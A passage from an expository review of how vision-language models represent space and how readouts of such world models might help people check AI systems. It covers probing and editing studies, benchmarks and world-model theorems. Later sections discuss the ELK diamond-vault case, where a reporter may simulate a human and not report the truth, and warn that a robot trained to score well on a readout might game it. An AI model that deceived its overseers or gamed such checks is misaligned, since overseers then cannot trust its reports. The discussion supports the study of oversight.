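The plot is weaker evidence than it seems, because 16 unrelated codes could also form a perfect grid. The researchers obtained each axis by averaging the differences between IDs in different columns or rows. For the horizontal axis, this amounts to adding up all 16 IDs with weights of −3, −1, 1 and 3 for the four columns. If the IDs were unrelated codes of equal length, all at right angles to one another, each ID's position on the axis would depend only on its own weight. The columns would therefore land at evenly spaced points, and the rows would do the same on the vertical axis.

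Another result makes that explanation unlikely. Kang and colleagues predicted the IDs from the position codes of the image tokens and found that three dimensions explained at least about 85 percent of the variation. With 16 unrelated codes, three dimensions could explain at most 20 percent. The IDs therefore seem to have a simple spatial structure.

#### Moving an object in the hidden state

The researchers then edited the hidden states for 100 photographs. At the word for one object, they added the ID for a new location and subtracted the ID for the mirror image of that location. This made the answer matching the added ID's side, "left" or "right", more likely, whatever the correct answer was.

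The results for other questions are more convincing, because a vector that only promoted the word "right" would not produce them. If an object starts to the left of its reference object, moving it left should increase the distance between them, while moving it right should at first reduce it. The paper's account of the direction is hard to follow, but the effect of an edit on "near" and "far" reversed when the object started on the other side. Moving an object between two others also made the model more likely to answer that it was between them.

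Across the 11 models, edits chosen to reverse the answer did so in a median of about 64 percent of cases, compared with 29.5 percent for random vectors of the same length. This comparison is essential because the edits were large. The formula, as written in the paper, scales each ID to five times the length of the hidden state being edited.

#### Depth, errors and video

The IDs describe a flat image, which leaves depth unclear. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, an edit that changed an object's height also changed whether the model described it as in front or behind. A model could learn this link from photographs, where objects higher in the frame are often farther away. The result shows that the model mixes height with depth, but the direction is unclear because the paper gives conflicting accounts of whether "above" goes with "front" or "behind".

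Kang and colleagues also used spatial IDs to look for the source of errors in LLaVA-1.5-7B and Llama-3.2-Vision-11B. They projected the hidden states for two objects onto the horizontal axis and compared the results with the objects' true positions. In both models, when the answer was wrong, the projected positions tended to be wrong too. The later layers were apparently using the positions they received, so the error had usually occurred earlier.

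They then blurred either the object in question or another part of the image. LLaVA's wrong answers depended less on the object and more on other regions than its correct answers did, which suggests that its encoder had failed to find the object. Llama showed no such difference, so the researchers suspect the problem lies in the step that transfers information from image to text. The evidence for Llama is weaker because it rests on failing to find a difference. The researchers call both diagnoses preliminary.

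In a small training experiment, a Qwen2 model with 2 billion parameters was rewarded for forming the correct spatial IDs at layer 11. After 3,200 steps, its accuracy on spatial questions about photographs rose from 77 to 91 percent, compared with 85 percent for ordinary training on the same data.

Video models have a similar code for time. The researchers put objects at different moments in eight-frame videos and extracted "temporal IDs" in the same way. In LLaVA-Video, adding a later frame's ID made "after" more likely, and adding an earlier frame's ID made "before" more likely. LLaVA-Video and VideoLLaMA3 receive the video's length and number of frames as text, so temporal IDs can form without a special position code for time.

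### The vision encoder and its backup

Spatial IDs show where position information ends up in a model, but not which part of the model first computes it. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues investigated this in five models with 2 to 12 billion parameters. Their simplest images contained three colored squares in a row, with prompts such as "The color of the square to the left of the green square is".

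They first replaced the hidden state at the last word of the prompt with one from a different image and question. In Qwen2-VL-7B, the swap had no effect through layer 19. When made in layers 20 to 22, it changed which square's color the model named. If the answer to the other question was the third square, for example, the model named the color of the third square in the original image. From layer 23 onward, the swap made the model name the color from the other image. The model therefore selected a place in the row first and then retrieved the color.

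#### Position in the background

Linear probes trained on the image tokens, before the language model had processed them, classified squares in new images as left, middle or right with nearly perfect accuracy. They also worked on tokens that contained only background, labeling the whole vertical strip around each square with that square's position.

To test whether the model used this information, Cui and colleagues made a second image with the squares in reverse order, so a red square on the left in the original was on the right in the second. They replaced the red square's tokens in the original with its tokens from the second image, and did the same for the square at the other end. Each color stayed in its original place, but its tokens now came from the image where it was on the opposite side. Replacing only the squares' tokens did not reliably change the answer, but replacing the full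 strips reliably made the model name the square on the wrong side.

In Gemma-3-4B, a probe could read the strips before the first attention layer, because every token in a column receives similar location information. At that stage, the strips reflect the columns of the grid, not the objects. In Qwen2-VL-7B, they form over the first five to ten layers. Later encoder layers in both models also represent an object's place in the row. From these layers, a probe could tell whether a square at one fixed location was the leftmost or rightmost of the three.

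#### Removing the encoder's information

The researchers tested whether the language model could work out the order by itself. They replaced each square's tokens with those of a square of the same color shown alone in the center of an image, and replaced the background tokens with tokens from an empty image. Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy on colored squares fell from 100 to 60 percent, compared with 33 percent for guessing.

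Under these conditions, replacing only the squares' tokens changed the answer, but only when the replacement was made in the middle layers of the language model. The language model had apparently formed its own representation of the order, tied closely to the squares themselves. Cui and colleagues conclude that the encoder is the main source of spatial information and that the language model provides a backup.

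The fall in accuracy may overstate the encoder's role. A square taken from the center of an image is probably still encoded as being in the center, so the language model had to overcome three misleading positions and supply the missing order. The ranking doesn't hold for every model. In Pixtral-12B, replacing the strips worked only in the middle layers of the language model, where the backup operates. Pixtral answered only 55 percent of the questions about squares correctly, while the other four models scored at least 98 percent.

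#### Amplifying position in photographs

The researchers also tried to correct errors on photographs by adding the probes' directions to all the image tokens. Accuracy rose from 53 to 72 percent for Gemma-3-4B and from 60 to 82 percent for Qwen2-VL-2B. These gains come from adding the directions at the best strength for each photograph, which requires knowing the correct answer. When they chose the strength using some errors and tested it on others, the probes' directions corrected 33 of 114 errors across the two models, compared with 16 for random directions.

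It is also unclear how this edit amplifies position. According to the paper, the edit adds the same vectors to every image token, so at that point it doesn't change the difference between a token on the left and one on the right. Directions from a probe trained on left and right also corrected errors about above and below almost as well as directions trained for that purpose. Cui and colleagues suggest that both axes share a code for "first" and "second", but the edit might also help in a way that has little to do with any particular position.

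### Where the accounts agree and differ

Both studies find that information about position starts in the image tokens and later affects the text. They also find position codes that transfer from one kind of object to another, much like the order codes in text-only models. In a simplified model, Kang and colleagues derive spatial IDs as position codes that attention copies from the image tokens to the object word. These IDs could therefore be how vision-language models pass on position information from the encoder.

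The results appear to conflict mainly on how late in the model the image tokens matter. In the mirror experiment, their influence faded after the middle layers. In the experiment with strips, changing them still affected Qwen2-VL-7B's answer almost until layer 24 of 28. The difference between the questions may explain this. "Is the dog to the left or right of the cat?" names both objects, so the model can attach a position to each word. "The color of the square to the left of the green square is" doesn't name the square that the model has to find, so no word in the prompt can hold that square's position, and the model has to return to the image for its color.

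The backup mechanism also differs from spatial IDs. It forms inside the language model, on the image tokens for objects, while spatial IDs form on words. It mainly encodes an object's place in the order, whereas the spatial IDs came from fixed locations in the image. So evidence that the backup is secondary doesn't show that spatial IDs are too.

### When the instruction gives the answer

A representation can also appear to encode a relation in an image because the text states it. In *Grounding Spatial Relations in a Compact World Model*, Wang, Wei and Ling (2026) found an extreme case in a small model that predicts how colored shapes move when pushed. The model received an image, a push and an instruction such as "move the red block to the left of the blue block", then predicted coordinates for both shapes. The researchers used those coordinates to determine the relation between the shapes.

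The predicted coordinates showed the correct relation 90 percent of the time with the instruction and 27 percent without it, close to the 25 percent expected by chance. When the instruction named a false relation, the coordinates matched the instruction in 94.5 percent of cases and the real scene in 2.3 percent. The model had turned the word "left" into coordinates that looked like a perceived layout. The probe that identified relations in Llama with near-perfect accuracy had a similar weakness, because the sentence contained the relation word.

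Wang and colleagues stopped giving the instruction to the part that predicts movement and used it only to score possible plans. They also trained the model to read the shapes' current coordinates from the image. The table gives results at medium difficulty, with two duplicate shapes in the scene. A random policy completed about 5 percent of the tasks, and a planner with a perfect simulator completed 71 percent.

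| Version | Relation correct, with instruction | Relation correct, without it | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the predictor | 90% | 27% | 14% |
| No instruction in the predictor, trained to read coordinates | 88% | 88% | 29% |
| No instruction, without that training | 46% | 52% | 30% |

The repaired model's accuracy no longer depends on the instruction. It completes twice as many tasks as the original, but no more than the version with neither the instruction nor the extra training. Better spatial information therefore didn't improve control, which the researchers attribute to errors that build up when the model predicts several steps ahead. The improvement was also narrow. When a model was trained on scenes with two duplicate shapes, its accuracy fell to about chance on scenes with none, which should have been easier.

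The problem seems to depend on whether the instruction names the quantity being tested. It appeared in BabyAI, a grid world whose instructions include phrases such as "on your left", but not in a block-pushing task whose instructions named only the blocks. The researchers found no published model with the relevant design to test, so they don't know how common the problem is outside their own experiments.

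This kind of leakage can't explain the spatial IDs, because the question used to extract them, "Is there a cup?", contains no spatial relation to copy. It also can't explain what the probes found in the image tokens, because the language model had not yet combined those tokens with the prompt.

Models that control robots can be sensitive to wording in other ways. *Same Goal, Different Words* (2026) tested three such models with two descriptions of the same goal that named the objects in a different order and used a different word for the relation. One description led to a stable placement 12.2 percentage points more often than the other. When the goal was to place mustard to the right of a box, 20 of 24 attempts succeeded with that description and two succeeded with the other. A model that turned both descriptions into the same target position should not show such a difference.

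### How well do current models do?

Small open models are now very good at simple questions about one photograph. In tests by Cui and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-8B correctly told left from right or above from below in 98.6 percent of cases, even though an answer counted only if it stayed correct when the options were reversed.

Scores are much lower when a model has to move around. *SpatialWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 760 tasks in simulated homes, streets and games. At each step, the model received only an image from its current viewpoint and a record of recent steps, then chose an action in words. GPT-5 did best, completing 17.4 percent of the tasks. The best open model, Qwen-3.5, completed 14.1 percent. The newer GPT-5.4 completed only 6.6 percent of the non-game tasks, compared with 14.4 percent for GPT-5.

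The models' average success rate was 50.2 percent on tasks that required handling objects but little exploration, and 4.2 percent on tasks that also required navigation. These figures don't measure spatial representation alone, because a model can fail a navigation task by not searching the right room, forgetting an earlier view or planning badly. Higher image resolution made little difference, so a lack of visual detail is probably not the main obstacle.

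Newer models also do poorly when they have to combine views without acting. *Same Space or Not* (2026) asks models to find a view that contradicts the others and explain why. On geometric contradictions, people were correct 83.3 percent of the time and GPT-6 Astra Pro 39.7 percent. On contradictions that involved rotation, people scored 76.01 percent and the best model 9.54 percent. Models can score below chance on this test because the wrong options attract systematic errors.

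*StateSight* (2026) tests whether models can reconstruct the state of a scene. GPT-5.5 scored 59.3 percent on the first task and 28.3 percent on the third, while Claude Sonnet 5 scored 53.3 and 7.3 percent. People's scores fell much less between the two tasks.

Models seem to have more trouble reasoning about another viewpoint than with general knowledge. On City-Cube, a test with several views of city scenes, the best model evaluated in *SpatialSkill* (2026) scored 73.4 percent on questions about world knowledge, close to the human score of 78.6 percent. On questions about another viewpoint, the best model scored 51.9 percent and people scored 87.4 percent. The evaluation did not include the strongest commercial models.

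### Missing information or unused information?

A model could fail these tests because its hidden states don't contain the necessary spatial information, or because it doesn't use the information they contain. In *Sophon*, Gazak, Swindle and Fletcher (2026) compared the two possibilities using images of red and blue dots. The red dots and blue dots form the same pattern, but one copy has been moved, rotated or resized. The images contain no familiar objects, so a model can't use its knowledge of where cups and books usually are.

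Four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters scored between 47 and 52 percent, close to chance. The commercial models Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 scored 77 to 83 percent, and people scored 84 to 94 percent on the same kinds of question. Yet linear probes on the open models' vision encoders recovered the direction of the change with 83 to 85 percent accuracy. Probes at the point where the language model produces its answer still distinguished left from right with 80 to 86 percent accuracy.

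The language models could also do the reasoning. When Gazak and colleagues supplied the dots' coordinates as text instead of an image, accuracy rose by 40 percentage points. They conclude that the models have the information but fail to convert it into an answer.

In fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, training only the earlier and middle layers of the language model produced almost all the improvement that came from training the whole language model, while training only the last layers produced at most 17 percent of that improvement. The information probes could recover from the vision encoder hardly changed.

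This supports the view that the model has the direction but fails to use it. But if a weighted sum can recover the direction just before the answer, training the last layers should have been enough to connect it to the right word. The probe may have relied on a pattern too weak or inconsistent for those layers to learn from. In that case, the information would be present, but the earlier layers would have to put it into a more usable form.

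Wang and Xu (2026), in *Knowing Isn't Always Saying*, studied the layer at which spatial IDs begin to affect the answer. They asked ten open models (4 to 32 billion parameters) which quarter of an image contained an object, then edited the hidden state at the object's name. The direction was available in early layers, but changing it there had almost no effect. In the middle and later layers, the edit switched answers to the target quarter 8 to 33 percentage points more often than a random vector did, depending on the model.

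Adding "Let's think step by step" nearly eliminated this effect in eight of the ten models. But the researchers measured the model's preference among the answer letters immediately after the prompt, when a model with that instruction would normally begin its reasoning. When they repeated the edit just before the actual answer in three models, it again shifted the preference toward the target letter. Timing may therefore explain part of the apparent loss, but it can't explain all of it. The edit still worked in all ten models when the prompt asked them to describe the object's location, which also calls for reasoning before the answer.

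An effect on the answer letters doesn't guarantee an effect on what the model writes. Janus-Pro-7B had the largest effect on the letters of any model, 40 percentage points with the descriptive prompt, but editing its hidden states while it generated full answers didn't change its accuracy.

Rotation looks more like a case of missing information. In the dot images, probes on the vision encoders recovered movement and changes of size with 97 to 100 percent accuracy, but rotation with only 57 to 78 percent. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered "counterclockwise" to all 200 questions about the direction of rotation, and fine-tuning on rotation alone left accuracy at chance. The best model in *Same Space or Not* also scored below 10 percent on rotation, but no one has probed the commercial models in that test to see whether they fail for the same reason.

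## How would a spatial world model help people check an AI system?

Probes and edits can sometimes show whether a model lacks an object's position or has it and fails to use it. Tehenan and colleagues hope that spatial representations will do more than explain wrong answers. They argue that representations people can interpret may bring a model's behavior closer to what people expect, and they name robotics as one area where this could make AI safer to use. The full argument has four premises:

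1. A system that acts well in many situations must have some model of its surroundings.
2. People can check spatial facts against the world.
3. If the system stores those facts in a known format, people can read them.
4. What people read helps them explain and predict what the system does.

Tehenan and colleagues cite theorems about control and decision-making to support the need for a model. The main reason to start with space is that spatial facts are checkable, a claim few people defend because it seems obvious. A person can check where a crate is with a tape measure, but has no instrument for checking whether a system has a good concept of fairness.

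In *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, Ruthenis (2023) expects the concepts in a capable system's world model to follow a stable format, because many parts of the system, such as its planner and its learned habits, would draw on that model. People who worked out the format could then read the whole world model at once instead of decoding it one feature at a time.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) say in *General agents contain world models* that one benefit of direct access to an agent's world model is being able to predict what the agent will do in safety-critical settings.

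### What the theorems prove

The oldest theorem comes from Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. They considered a regulator, such as an airport control tower, that responds to events so that the outcome varies as little as possible. They measured this variation by its entropy:

$$H(Z) = -\sum_k p(z_k)\log p(z_k)$$

Here the *p* terms are the probabilities of the possible outcomes, and the entropy is zero when the outcome is always the same.

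Suppose that, in one state of the system, the regulator sometimes takes an action that leads to outcome A and sometimes one that leads to outcome B. It could make the outcomes less evenly spread by favoring whichever is already more common. Going from a 60–40 split to a 70–30 split, for example, lowers the entropy from 0.97 to 0.88 bits. An optimal regulator has already minimized the entropy, so all the actions it takes in a given state must lead to the same outcome. Using only one of those actions would not change the outcome, so the simplest optimal regulator assigns one action to each state.

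In the theorem, "model" means only that assignment. A timer that cuts the power to a building at midnight counts as a model of the lights, because it takes the same action whichever lights are on and the building goes dark, although nothing in the timer corresponds to which lights were on. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that some equally good regulators are not models even in this sense, because they are unnecessarily complex. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) notes that critics have objected to the loose definitions and to a proof that doesn't clearly establish the theorem's main claim.

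Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, adds that in the theorem's proof, the regulator sees the system's state directly, so it never has to work it out. He gives four conditions under which an agent has to store a model. It must make optimal decisions, it must keep earlier information for later use, storing information must carry a penalty, and information that arrives later must determine which of many possible tasks it faces.

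A robot that looks around a room, leaves, and only then learns which object to fetch could meet these conditions. Since the request could be for any object, the robot has to remember where all of them are, or more exactly, the probability of each possible arrangement given what it saw. This theorem comes closest to requiring a spatial world model, but it doesn't specify how the robot encodes this information. A robot that gave each possible arrangement an arbitrary code number would satisfy the theorem, and people couldn't read its memory without the codebook.

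*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proved a version of the theorem that applies to every good regulator. An observer can always interpret the regulator's internal states as beliefs about its environment that change consistently as new information arrives. However, the observer supplies both the goal and the interpretation, and the beliefs may be trivial. For example, the timer's "belief" could be that any of the lights might be on.

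#### Theorems about agents

Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that if an agent's decisions stay close to optimal after a wide range of changes to its environment, it must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. In their example, a doctor moves to a ward where the patients have received a different treatment. To keep making good decisions without trial and error, the doctor needs to know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases cause symptoms. The theorem covers hidden facts, such as the diseases, but it assumes that the agent's decision doesn't change the environment, so it applies to making a diagnosis but not to moving a crate. Richens and Everitt expect that the result can be extended to cases where the decision does change the environment.

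Richens and colleagues later covered agents that do change their environment. Their method gives an agent a choice between two goals and records which one it pursues. For instance, someone might tell a maintenance robot either to repair a machine or to alert an engineer. If a competent robot sets off to find the engineer, that is probably the course more likely to succeed. Enough of these choices reveal how likely each action is to lead to each result, with an error of at most

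$$\left|\hat P - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

*P* is the true probability, $\hat P$ is the estimate, and *n* is the largest number of subgoals the agent can pursue in sequence. δ is the largest fraction by which the agent's success rate falls short of the best possible rate. Suppose a robot's gripper picks up a box on 90 percent of attempts and δ is 0.1. The estimate could be wrong by up to 22 percentage points if the robot can handle 5 subgoals in sequence, 6 points if it can handle 51, and 2 points if it can handle 501.

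The researchers also tested a version of the method on agents in a small artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents violated the theorem's assumptions by failing completely at some goals, but the average error still fell as they learned to handle longer sequences. The theorem does not apply to agents that pursue only immediate results. Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent can be optimal without its choices revealing anything about these probabilities.

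None of this shows that people could read a robot's beliefs about where things are. The 2025 theorem covers actions that change the environment, but it assumes that the agent always sees the environment's complete state, so a robot that met this assumption couldn't be wrong about where a crate is. The 2024 theorem allows for hidden facts but doesn't cover such actions. A warehouse robot both moves things and loses sight of them. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the 2025 theorem to agents that see only part of their environment.

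Richens and colleagues also recover a model of how the environment really works, not of how the agent represents it. To recover the agent's own model, they would have to assume that the agent acts nearly optimally according to that model. They don't claim that the agent uses the model they recover to plan. "Contains a world model" here means only that someone could reconstruct one from the agent's choices. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that the term "world model" is now so broad that even a policy for choosing actions can count as containing one.

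### Is there a single format to read?

The theorems leave the format open, so that part of the argument depends on experiments. Ruthenis concedes that the evidence was mixed in 2023. Researchers had used a method called ROME to edit a language model so that it treated the Eiffel Tower as being in Rome. The edit changed the model's responses to prompts about the tower, but its responses to prompts about Rome didn't mention the tower. They should have if the model kept all its facts about Rome in one place. Ruthenis suspects the evidence was mixed partly because researchers had failed to find the unified model and partly because the systems weren't yet capable enough to need one.

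Later work is inconclusive, but it doesn't suggest that the models tested use a unified format. Qin and colleagues found that models with up to about 70 billion parameters mostly stored separate links between objects, and one of their edits also produced an error in only one direction. People could still read the links, but they would have to work out the layout themselves and check whether the links were consistent.

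### A robot that drives into a crate

Suppose a warehouse robot carrying a load down an aisle drives into a crate of glassware on the right. The crash doesn't show whether the robot misjudged where the crate was, or located it correctly and made no attempt to avoid it. A better camera might fix the first problem, while the second might require different training.

Now suppose the engineers have a readout, a probe that converts the robot's hidden states into positions, and it showed the crate on the left at the time of the crash. That would explain the accident, since a robot that avoids crates will keep to the right if it represents this one as being on the left. The engineers can test this explanation in a simulator by editing the stored position and repeating the trip.

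| Explanation of the crash | Readout at the time | Path if the crate is stored on the left | Path if the crate is stored on the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong position, sound goal | Left | Right | Left |
| Goal ignores crates | Right | Right | Right |
| Goal rewards touching crates | Right | Left | Right |
| Robot doesn't use what the probe reads | Either | Right | Right |

The goal of touching crates could come from a faulty training signal that counted contact with a crate as a delivery.

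If the path never changes, the robot may not be trying to avoid crates, or it may steer using something other than what the probe reads. To investigate, the engineers can change the crate's stored position to the left and tell the robot to fetch the crate. If the robot drives left, it uses the stored position for at least one task, so it more likely crashed because it wasn't trying to avoid the crate. This isn't certain, because different parts of the network could handle fetching and avoiding objects.

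The logic behind this kind of test, as Richens and colleagues describe it, is that an agent's behavior depends on its goal and on how the world works, so knowing two of the three helps determine the third. Researchers call inferring a goal from behavior and a world model "inverse reinforcement learning", and they generally need to know how the agent behaves in several environments to determine the goal fully. Each edit to the stored position in effect gives the robot another environment without anyone moving a crate.

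#### Correcting the position

Editing hidden states is useful for diagnosis but is probably a poor way to repair a working robot. Letting the robot look again would be better, because a new observation can update everything that depends on the crate's position, while an edit may change one copy of that position and miss others. An edit may also work only in some directions. Tehenan and colleagues could steer Llama toward "left" but hardly ever toward "behind". In *State of Interpretability & Ideas for Scaling Up*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, the speaker says that researchers have not yet established any setting where steering is a good idea.

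#### Reading the belief or the truth

Engineers normally train a probe on true positions, so it can miss a robot's mistaken beliefs. Suppose the robot's hidden states contain both a fresh camera image with the crate on the right and an old map with the crate on the left, and the robot steers by the old map. A probe trained on true positions will learn to rely on the camera information, because that is usually more accurate. It will then put the crate on the right, and the engineers will wrongly conclude that the robot had the correct position and ignored it, mistaking its false belief for a bad goal.

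A readout of a robot's spatial model could easily be right when the robot is wrong, since probes have recovered correct answers from language models that answered wrongly. To help people check the robot, the readout has to be wrong whenever the robot is wrong. Kang and colleagues found some evidence of this match for spatial IDs, which tended to show wrong positions when a vision-language model gave wrong answers.

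### The diamond in the vault

The engineers could at least measure where the crate was. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a case in which people may not be able to make such a check. An AI system predicts what security cameras will show after a series of actions. The cameras point at a diamond in a vault, but some actions would tamper with them so that they keep showing the diamond after a thief has taken it. The system may have represented the tampering in order to predict the images, even though the images look normal. ARC asks how to train the system to report what it has represented.

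Suppose people train a "reporter" to read the system's hidden states and answer whether the diamond is in the vault. They supply the correct answers for training by looking at the images. According to *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the reporter could become a direct translator, which converts what the system represents about the diamond into an answer, or a human simulator, which works out what a person would conclude from the images. The two give the same answers as long as people judge the images correctly.

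A linear probe shows how this happens. Let *d* be 1 if the diamond is in the vault and *c* be 1 if the cameras show it there, with 0 otherwise. Suppose the hidden state contains both, and the probe computes

$$\hat y = w_d\,d + w_c\,c$$

If no one tampers with the cameras during training, *d* and *c* are always equal, so any two weights that add up to 1 give perfect answers, however many examples there are. After a theft with faked images, *d* is 0 and *c* is 1, so the output equals the weight on *c*, which could be anything. A common training method that favors small weights would set both to one half, putting the output exactly midway between "stolen" and "safe".

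People could stage some thefts by removing the diamond and playing old footage. These examples would separate *d* from *c*, but people can stage only the tricks they think of. A reporter could learn to give the answer that a person who knew about those tricks would give, and still be wrong about a new one.

ARC's *ELK prize results* discusses a strategy that uses pairs of cases with identical images, where the diamond is safe in one case and stolen in the other. A human simulator has to give the same answer to both, so the strategy rewards reporters that respond to what is actually happening. But the two cases also differ in other ways. A reporter could respond to the presence of a thief, for instance, and then fail when an employee takes the diamond.

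In *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, ARC turned to looking for predictions that the system computes in an unusual way. Normally, the system predicts that the cameras will show a diamond because there is one in the vault. If it makes the same prediction because someone will fake the images, the calculation behind it should be different. Friedl and colleagues (2026) have since defined the whole problem formally with causal influence diagrams, which show how an agent's observations, decisions and rewards depend on one another.

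Richens and colleagues suggest that their theorem could lead to a solution, because it guarantees that people can extract an accurate world model from a capable enough agent. But the proof assumes that nothing is hidden from the agent, and they say it isn't clear what an agent would have to learn about hidden facts. The guarantee therefore doesn't yet apply to the vault.

#### The same problem without a thief

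A readout can track the wrong thing even without deliberate deception. Suppose the engineers train their probe on positions from the warehouse's stock database. The probe may learn where the database lists each crate. If the robot sees a worker move a crate from bay 12 to bay 14, but the worker doesn't record the move, the readout may still give bay 12. When the robot drives to bay 14, the engineers will think it has made a mistake, although the error is in their readout.

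Similarly, the coordinates predicted by Wang, Wei and Ling's model of colored shapes mostly repeated the instruction, so they would have been of little use for checking how the model represented the scene.

### What a readout can miss

A probe covers only the variables its designer chose. Engineers who probe only for crates won't discover that a robot also tracks the people walking past. This choice can also make a representation look more detailed than it is. For example, a probe trained on coordinates can produce a world map from a representation that contains only country labels.

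Richens and colleagues similarly argue that a probe can leave it unclear whether the world model is in the agent, in the probe or in both. Their method uses only the agent's choices, so it works without access to the network's internals. But someone still has to state the goals in terms of particular states of the world, which also means choosing variables. This matters little for a narrow safety question, such as whether the robot has the crate in the right place, but it matters more when people want to know whether they have overlooked something.

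Unfamiliar situations are a more serious problem, because accidents are more likely in them and engineers will have tested the readout on them least. Barenholtz's probes, for example, failed badly on continents left out of their training. Engineers can reduce the risk by testing on whole warehouses left out of training, but they can't test every situation in advance.

Even a readout that is usually right can produce too many false alarms. Suppose a robot's world model puts a crate in the wrong place on 10 of 10,000 trips, and the readout itself is wrong on 1 percent of trips. An alarm that goes off whenever the readout disagrees with the measured position will catch about 10 real errors and raise about 100 false alarms. About one alarm in eleven will be real, and people may soon start to ignore the alarms.

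A layout also doesn't show what a system is trying to do. Two robots could have identical maps, yet one might deliver a crate and the other smash it. Ruthenis accepts that reading the world model wouldn't show engineers a system's plans or values, but argues that it would still be enough. If the world model contained a concept such as "what this person wants", engineers could train the system to pursue it. They could also keep only the world model and train a new decision-maker to use it.

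Both proposals need much more than a spatial world model, which represents objects such as crates and shelves but not what anyone wants. A layout can rule out some explanations of what a robot did, as in the aisle example. It helps least when a robot with a harmful goal behaves just as a well-designed one would, because then there is no suspicious behavior to explain.

### Requirements for a trustworthy readout

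Before relying on a readout of a robot's stored positions, engineers should check that it meets these requirements:

1. It predicts positions much better than the same kind of probe does when trained on the raw input or on a network with random weights.
2. The correct positions used to test it come from direct measurement, and the tests include cases where the cameras, records or instructions are wrong.
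3. When the robot acts on a wrong position, the readout gives that position and not the true one.
4. Editing the stored position changes the robot's actions as predicted in several different tasks and leaves unrelated actions alone. Random edits of the same size don't have this effect.
5. It works in buildings and with objects that were not in its training data, and it passes the tests again each time the robot is retrained.
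6. It indicates when it is uncertain, and its false alarms are rare enough for people to take every alarm seriously.
7. No one has trained the robot to score well on it. A robot rewarded for forming the correct spatial IDs, for example, might learn to produce the right reading without steering by it.

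## Do models represent space as people do, and does that make them aligned?

People could read a robot's stored layout more easily if the robot divided up space as they do. Tehenan and colleagues hope that such a system would also behave more as people expect, but that hope treats two meanings of "aligned" as one. Representational alignment is the degree to which two systems, such as a model and a person, treat the same things as similar and different. In AI safety, an aligned system is one that acts as people want. A system can be aligned in the first sense but not the second, just as a burglar can picture a house's layout exactly as its owner does and use that knowledge to rob it.

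### How similar representations could help

Representational alignment could still help a system do what people want, partly by making communication easier. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, give the example of an alchemist and a chemist, who represent the world so differently that they have trouble learning from each other. Similarly, a worker who tells a robot to put a crate "with the others by the door" relies on the robot to group the crates as the worker does.

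Another reason is that people could predict the robot's mistakes. If a robot has trouble with the same things as its operator, the operator can guess when to check its work.

A robot with human-like representations might also generalize better from a few examples. For instance, someone might point out three spots that count as "near the door" and expect the robot to recognize a fourth. Sucholutsky and Griffiths tested a version of this idea. They found that models whose representations were either very similar to people's or very different from them learned well from few examples, while models in between did worst.

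A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose a person and a model answer the same yes-or-no questions and agree with probability *p*. If "yes" and "no" are equally common, each of the model's answers provides this much information about the person's answer, in bits:

$$I = 1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Agreement of 90 percent and agreement of 10 percent both give 0.53 bits of information, while agreement of 50 percent gives none. The owner of a robot that always confuses left with right can easily correct it by reversing every answer, but if the robot confuses them half the time, reversing its answers would still leave half of them wrong.

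### Where the inference fails

*Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) reviews research from cognitive science, neuroscience and machine learning. It concludes that representational alignment neither guarantees aligned behavior nor is necessary for it. For example, it cites evidence that more accurate image classifiers often match human similarity judgments less well.

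A system can do what people want without representing space as they do. A satellite navigation system stores coordinates for millions of roads and searches through them in a way that no driver could, yet it directs people where they want to go. Representing space as people do also doesn't make a system aligned, because a layout contains no goals. A burglar and a homeowner can have the same mental map of a house and want different things.

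The usual measures can also give a high score to a system that acts wrongly. Representational similarity analysis gives a layout and its mirror image the same score, so a robot with a mirrored map of a kitchen could score perfectly and still put every cup on the wrong side of the sink. *Towards Integrated Alignment* (2025) adds that researchers may measure alignment on concepts that hardly affect how a system performs its task.

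Two systems can agree with each other and both be wrong. *The Curious Case of Representational Alignment* (2024), which examines artificial agents that develop their own signals for describing images, therefore measures how well the agents' representations match each other separately from how well they match the images.

Shared mistakes can make a system harder to supervise. Suppose a robot misjudges directions in 10 percent of cases, and so does the person who checks its plans. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong in about 1 percent of cases. If they make the same errors, both are wrong in 10 percent of cases, and the person catches none of the robot's mistakes. Making a robot err as people do can therefore make its mistakes easier to predict but harder for people to notice.

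### Is human spatial intuition Euclidean?

The argument also depends on our knowing what human spatial intuition is like. The definition from Tehenan and colleagues doesn't make any of its three axes easier to use than the others.

In 1990, the psychologists Nancy Franklin and Barbara Tversky tested whether people find it equally easy to locate objects along all three axes. Participants read stories that described them in a scene, such as a theater, with objects above, below, in front, behind, to the left and to the right. After the story described them turning to face a different object, they had to say which object was now in each direction. They answered fastest for above and below, more slowly for front and back, and slowest for left and right.

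Franklin and Tversky attributed the order of response times to the body and to gravity. Up and down differ because things fall, and front and back differ because people see and walk forward, but the left and right sides of the body are nearly the same. When the story described participants as lying down, so that head and feet no longer lined up with gravity, front and back became the fastest. Two other explanations predict different results. If people read positions off a uniform layout, all six directions should take about the same time. If they imagined turning to look, "behind" should take longest, because it requires the largest turn.

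This evidence concerns how people use a layout. The layout itself could still be Euclidean, even if some parts of it are harder to access than others. The differences nearly disappear in a simpler task. In *An integrated cognitive model of visuospatial relation tracking*, Khemlani, Bio and Trafton (2026) showed 100 people pictures of two labeled balls and asked questions such as "Is the H ball above the W ball?" Accuracy was 93 percent for left and right, 95 percent for above and 94 percent for below.

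#### Reno and San Diego

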